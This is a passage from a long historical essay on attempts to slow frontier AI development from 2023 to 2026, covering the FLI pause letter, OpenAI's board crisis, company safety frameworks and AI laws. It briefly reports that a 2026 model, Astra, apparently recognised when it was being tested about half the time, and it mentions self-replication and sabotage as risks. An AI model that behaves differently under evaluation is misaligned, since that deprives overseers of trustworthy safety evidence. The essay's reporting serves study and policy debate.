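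OpenAI doubted that a quiet launch would help much, because it had recently seen that people notice new abilities when anyone can try them. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had released with little publicity while still testing GPT-4. It gave no reason for deciding against waiting another six months. By then Google was preparing a rival chatbot, and Microsoft had been running Bing's chatbot on GPT-4 since February, so some of the public was already using GPT-4 while OpenAI was still making it safe. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude the same day.

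## The pause letter and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023 and 2024

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter it had organised in Puerto Rico in 2015 had not asked anyone to slow down. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and many people saw this as another attempt to slow AI.

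### What the institute asked for, and who signed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause covering all the main developers. If they did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work on AI could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

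In the letter, the institute quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their training compute grew. The institute wrote that this point had arrived.

A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" might mean. Training compute is a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so outsiders could only have guessed where to put the threshold. Some people feared that other countries would catch up during a pause, and the institute answered that six months was too short for that.

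More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public at the end of March. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, signed as head of Conjecture, a small laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made modern neural networks work, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had advised on the text and signed it. Three researchers at DeepMind also signed, according to The Decoder. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign. The number of signatures eventually passed 30,000, though a few early ones were fakes that pranksters added after the letter leaked.

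Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected to the letter, which cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. They wrote that the institute was inflating what the models could do and diverting attention from the companies already doing harm with them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea because AI was doing so much good. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign, arguing in *Time* magazine that six months was far too little and that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

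### What the laboratories did in the six months

Altman responded on 13 April at an event at MIT. Business Insider reports that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but said it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said an early version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that the company was not training it and did not plan to "for some time". OpenAI announced only in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, so it may have gone six months without the kind of training run the institute had in mind. But Altman mentioned GPT-5 to correct the letter, and nothing suggests that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans.

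Google most clearly went against the institute's request. In April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. It released Gemini in December and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

In spring 2023, Anthropic was showing investors a plan, which TechCrunch obtained, for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It released Claude 2 in July. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company on 25 September, three days after the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended.

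eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports that Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about three weeks before his signature became public. By April he was reportedly seeking investors and had bought thousands of specialised chips from Nvidia. When he launched the company as xAI in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had reasoned the same way in his first email to Musk about OpenAI in 2015. xAI's chatbot Grok, which appeared in November, was weaker than GPT-4 on the company's own tests. Musk therefore probably complied with the literal terms of the pause letter, but only because his company had started late.

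### What the organisers and signatories expected

In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" had been to legitimise the worry, because people were afraid to voice it in case others called them scaremongers. He said he was overwhelmed by how well this had worked, and mentioned hearings in the US Senate. He said the companies were all driving at full speed towards a cliff because there was a lot of money just beyond the edge.

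The institute had written in March that its proposal could help to build political will, so Tegmark did not invent that aim afterwards to claim success. The same document said the institute's "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate, but the institute may have hoped for this without expecting it.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. When they signed, almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield signed because he thought people needed to notice the risks, but he said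 a thousand signatures would make no difference, while regulators would. Others worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power.

This was an essay for a university course that nobody had peer reviewed, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who ignore them. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat the 30,000 signatures as votes for a pause, or as evidence that all the signers expected extinction. It may also help explain why the companies found the letter easy to resist, since many of its most expert supporters would not have been surprised or especially disappointed when they did.

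One of the people interviewed, Peter Reiner, thought the letter had given companies an excuse to be cautious and that they had slowed down. The institute's own leaders disagreed. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up", with huge investments in equipment for training larger models. Aguirre had a reason to stress the danger, but the companies did make those investments.

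Aguirre did see progress in politics, pointing to President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the first government summit on AI safety, held in Britain in November 2023. It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. The EU had been preparing its law since 2021, and politicians had also been trying out ChatGPT. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained six months later that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done damage. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he said the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

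### Hinton's departure and a sentence about extinction

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton was 75 and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had once believed that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Part of him now regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it.

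Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He did not think anyone could stop the research, since China would carry on if America stopped, and he wanted more people to work on controlling AI. Google lost nobody essential to Gemini when he resigned. But nobody could accuse him of not understanding the technology, and for the press that made him a far more effective messenger than the institute.

Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had not signed the March letter, also signed.

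They could do so because the sentence committed them to nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the center, wanted it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still agree about the danger. Critics suspected that companies were telling governments their products might end the world partly to advertise how powerful those products were, and perhaps to win rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Altman had been writing about extinction since before OpenAI existed, so he probably meant the warning, though he could also benefit from it.

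The statement did make the fear respectable. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. None of the chief executives who signed the statement announced a delay to any model. Fortune (2023) reported in July that Hendrycks had become an adviser to xAI.

### How a board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive

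OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose profits were capped at 100 times their stake in the first round. The nonprofit's board controlled both organizations, and its directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity ahead of investors' interests. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

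OpenAI's directors had the right to shut the company down if they thought its mission required it. People worried about AI had wanted a board with this kind of power for years. The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind had no visible powers.

Earlier in 2023 three directors had left for different reasons, including Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Six remained, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had been Hinton's student. The other three, who were independent, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. If Sutskever sided with the independent directors, they would have four of the six votes.

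Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, before the trial in Musk's lawsuit, that he had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In the autumn of 2023 the independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

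Toner had meanwhile quarrelled with Altman over a paper. In October she and two Georgetown colleagues published a study of costly signals, meaning actions that convince others of someone's intentions because they require a sacrifice that a bluffer would be unlikely to make. They gave Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an example, and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused at other companies. Altman told Toner that criticism from a director could harm OpenAI. Sutskever thought it strange that she had written the paper and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed. If so, his response to the paper troubled the board more than the disagreement over it.

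### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the four directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did.

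Most of OpenAI's staff were bewildered, and investors began pressing for Altman's return. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who recalled the exchange, thought this might be true in some extreme case but definitely not in this one.

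That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over both. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the Amodeis were excited but saw practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Toner disputed this account in a public reply that the Marketing AI Institute quotes, saying she had not arranged the call and disagreeing that the other directors had favoured a merger.

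On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who also signed, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He has said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

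Many employees admired Altman, and many were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done. They also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

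### Whether the directors were trying to slow AI

Many people assumed the directors had dismissed Altman because he was developing AI too fast. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, and Sutskever led research on controlling superintelligence. Reuters reported during the crisis that researchers had written to the board about a dangerous breakthrough called Q*, although a source told *The Verge* that the board had never received such a letter. In October 2024, after winning a Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman, whom he considered more concerned with profits than with safety.

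The directors did little to suggest that they removed Altman to slow AI development. They did not propose to delay a model or cancel a training run. They first chose Murati to run the company, and she had led the teams that built ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their next choice, Shear, fits that explanation better, because he had said that September that AI development should go much more slowly. But after taking the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

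OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 they published a summary of its findings. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This evidence would be weak on its own, because the new directors had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never released the full report. But the people who wanted Altman gone have said much the same under oath about why he was dismissed.

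Murati had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in his memo. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that the jury at Musk's trial in May 2026 watched her recorded testimony that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to the Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she described her issues with him as "very much around management". She had still wanted him back, because she thought the company might fall apart and the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

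Sutskever agreed that the process had been rushed and blamed this on the directors' inexperience. Questioned by one of OpenAI's lawyers, he also admitted that he had not checked some of Murati's stories with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

One of those stories did concern safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Sutskever's memo contains a similar complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster GPT-4 that OpenAI announced that November, but he did not know whether it had gone through the review. Zilis told the court that the directors had also been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released in 2022 without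 any communication with them.

Safety mattered indirectly to Altman's dismissal. Directors cannot do their job of stopping a dangerous release unless they can trust the chief executive to tell them what the company is about to release and who has tested it. That is true whether they want AI to go faster or slower. The best-supported reading is that the directors were trying to regain control of OpenAI. They might later have used that control to slow some of the company's work, but they lost it before it was clear whether they would.

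Even if the dismissal had lasted, it might not have slowed the development of advanced AI much. Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and was ready to employ its staff, who would have lost some weeks or months in moving. A merger with Anthropic might have slowed development more, by turning two competitors into one. OpenAI lost five days to the crisis, and three of the people most likely to object to a future release left its board. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that their experience had persuaded them that companies could not govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate them.

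### The Superalignment team and its promised compute

In July 2023, before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, formerly of DeepMind, led this Superalignment team and gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI about as capable as a human researcher, check it thoroughly, and then have it do most of the remaining research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips, even if the team got everything it was promised.

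The team's best-known experiment, published that December, tested whether a weak model could train a strong one, because people will one day have to train models that know more than they do. The researchers used a model of GPT-2's level to label examples, many of them wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed on language tasks at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weak model but below its own best. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to how companies train their models.

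Sutskever hardly worked at OpenAI after the crisis and announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned at the same time. Three days later he explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

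Several people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Leike's complaint about compute is consistent with the report, though he did not accuse anyone of breaking a specific promise.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. In June Sutskever founded another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence and sell no other product first. When asked under oath why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and did not mention safety.

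### The right to warn

Unlike Leike, many former employees thought they could not criticise OpenAI in public. Days after Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The promise itself was secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI dropped it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

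On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that the laboratories have little duty to share what they know about the dangers of their models, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer limited help because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also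 asked the companies not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed, even if that person disclosed some confidential information.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. None of the laboratories seems to have accepted the whole list. The thirteen had asked laboratories only to let the people who train models speak, while the Future of Life Institute had asked them to pause training.

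## Company promises and laws meant to stop dangerous development, 2023 to 2026

By June 2024, when the thirteen employees asked for a right to warn, some laboratories had already promised to limit what they built, in documents called safety frameworks. In the strictest of these, a company promised to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if it could not make the model safe. These companies would pause only if a particular danger appeared, not on a fixed date as the Future of Life Institute had asked. Meanwhile, governments argued over whether to make such promises compulsory.

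### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner produce a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add certain safeguards before going further, and must stop if it cannot add them.

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. Paul Christiano and the testing group at his Alignment Research Center had been developing the idea. The testing group later became the independent organisation METR. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events that would not have happened without the model and were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

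Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2 was ASL-2, because its information about weapons was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be of much use. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for copying with a list of tasks, and a model that succeeded at half of them would count as ASL-3. Anthropic also had to count any ability that someone could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of what the original training cost.

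Each level required two sets of safeguards. The first protected the model's weights, or parameters, from theft. Anthropic had to have these in place before it trained a model to that level, so poor security could halt training. The second, which included filters for dangerous questions, had to be in place before anyone used the model, so poor filters could only delay its use.

Anthropic wrote that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so. It allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

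A year later Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that it had broken a few of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk was low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), revised that October, was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the revision also widened the exception, so that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

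### The stronger protections of May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that someone might be able to use the model to try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

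Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the measures. Separate programs, called classifiers, read users' questions and the model's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of material about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve any access to the model's weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's weights are such big files that a thief would need a long time to copy them at the limited speed, and somebody might notice the theft in progress.

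There were two reasons to doubt that Anthropic was keeping its word. Eight days before the release, it had changed the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. And as the forum post pointed out, Anthropic still had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said in announcing the release that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 protections, which may well have been true but was not what it had promised in 2023.

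Anthropic's announcement mentions no delay to Claude Opus 4, and there is no known case of the policy delaying any other model before 2026. The policy did change how the company released its models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons. Engineers in many departments, most of whom had other priorities, had to build the classifiers into the company's products and deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked by mistake. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and helped develop the idea of such policies, but he is equally frank about what he thinks the policy did badly.

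### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company kept the ASL-3 protections but no longer promised to stop whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It listed what it would do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest security measures to the industry list. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

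In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic mainly argued that one careful company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so by its own account it gave up the pledge because of what a pause might do in future.

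Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected to tell when a model became dangerous, and to use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, though passing did not prove that the risk was high. A large trial it had supported in a real laboratory gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need next might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states.

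Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also wanted to remove a temptation that the old policy had created. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and admitting that one had done so could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the abilities in question, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

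This is a flaw in any framework where the company sets the test, judges the results and faces the penalty for failing. One remedy is to reduce the penalty, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else judge the results. Version 3.0 requires outside reviewers only when a risk report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, although in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to ask for a review at other times.

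Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to help achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise would apply if even one competitor close behind could not make that argument. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other cases, and in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

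### What the critics replied

Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that Anthropic had always been free to revise its own. He accepts that the company let people believe it had bound itself. In a reply to Karnofsky under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the website LessWrong, a critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

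Anthropic's official statements support the critic. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 reply to the British government, called the company's commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Researchers choosing an employer, or officials wondering whether they needed a law, could reasonably have relied on that.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost nobody thought Anthropic should carry out a senseless pause merely because it had promised to. His complaint was that a company must answer for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right, and for making a promise it was sure to break.

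Whether the pledge was worth keeping depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would have looked deluded, and its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire people. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. They think a report that admits a high risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Both predictions were guesses, because nobody had tried such a pause.

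Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they thought a company that says only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Under the old policy, once a model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the danger from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so the company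 did not devise the whole revision to avoid this one threshold. It had also promised before the change to write reports on the danger of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, first published in December 2023, to say that it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) summarizes this as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well.

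The clause is less permissive than that. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. And if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one incautious company can weaken the promises of all the others. OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause.

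The closest known case of a safety framework delaying a training run came in the summer of 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development at the highest level of danger, but the company also had other reasons for alarm that summer.

### The summits from Bletchley to Paris

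Governments had at first encouraged these promises. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes. Before the meeting, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not agree to limit the training of such systems. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models, but neither institute could forbid their release.

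The firmest promise came at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and no signatory is known to have delayed a model because of them.

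The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The final statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

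The promises made in Seoul still stood after the Paris summit, and several companies published frameworks around that time. But the promises had depended partly on the expectation that governments would eventually enforce something similar, and by early 2025 the American government plainly did not intend to.

### American rules on reporting, and California's attempt at more

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the first binding American rule. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about its plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was roughly five times the computation used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. One of Nvidia's best chips at the time could do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take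 about a month to reach the threshold.

The order required companies to report on such a training run but did not let officials stop one. Frazier wrote in May 2024 that regulation did not seem to have substantially changed the laboratories' long-term ambitions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The order is not known to have delayed a training run or a release.

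California came closer to a law that could stop a model in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill could have delayed both the training and the release of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not then have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these rules.

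Supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, said that the bill required little more than the companies had already promised, and that only very rich developers would have to comply. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Altman had told Musk in 2015 that their laboratory, OpenAI, would support all regulation, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it might drive talent out of California and that the federal government should make such rules.

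Other opponents worried that companies might stop publishing models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with such a model and could be sued over it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would hurt universities and small firms, which depend on other people's models. A late amendment limited the shutdown rule to copies that the developer still controlled, but opponents still worried about lawsuits.

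Any law of this kind would also be hard to apply, because somebody must decide which abilities are dangerous and there is no agreed way to prove a model safe. 80,000 Hours compares such a law to telling a builder to prove that a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. In 2026, testers found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. Even when a model fails such a test, it already exists and somebody could steal it.

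Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so model size cannot have been his only objection to the earlier bill. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who raise concerns. The strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law gives officials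 no power to block training or a release.

California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a promise there to pause development would have some legal force. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets the requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it was free to rewrite its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 is not known to have delayed any model.

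New York's RAISE Act, which also requires companies to publish safety frameworks, takes effect only in January 2027. Illinois added an audit law in July 2026. An auditor can find that a company is not doing what it said it would, but requiring audits does not in itself hold back a model, and the law is not known to have delayed any. SB 1047 would have required developers to hold back a model that was too dangerous, and it needed only the governor's signature to become law. Karnofsky overlooked it when he wrote that no regulation requiring a pause under certain circumstances had come close to passing.

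### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest of these powers. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

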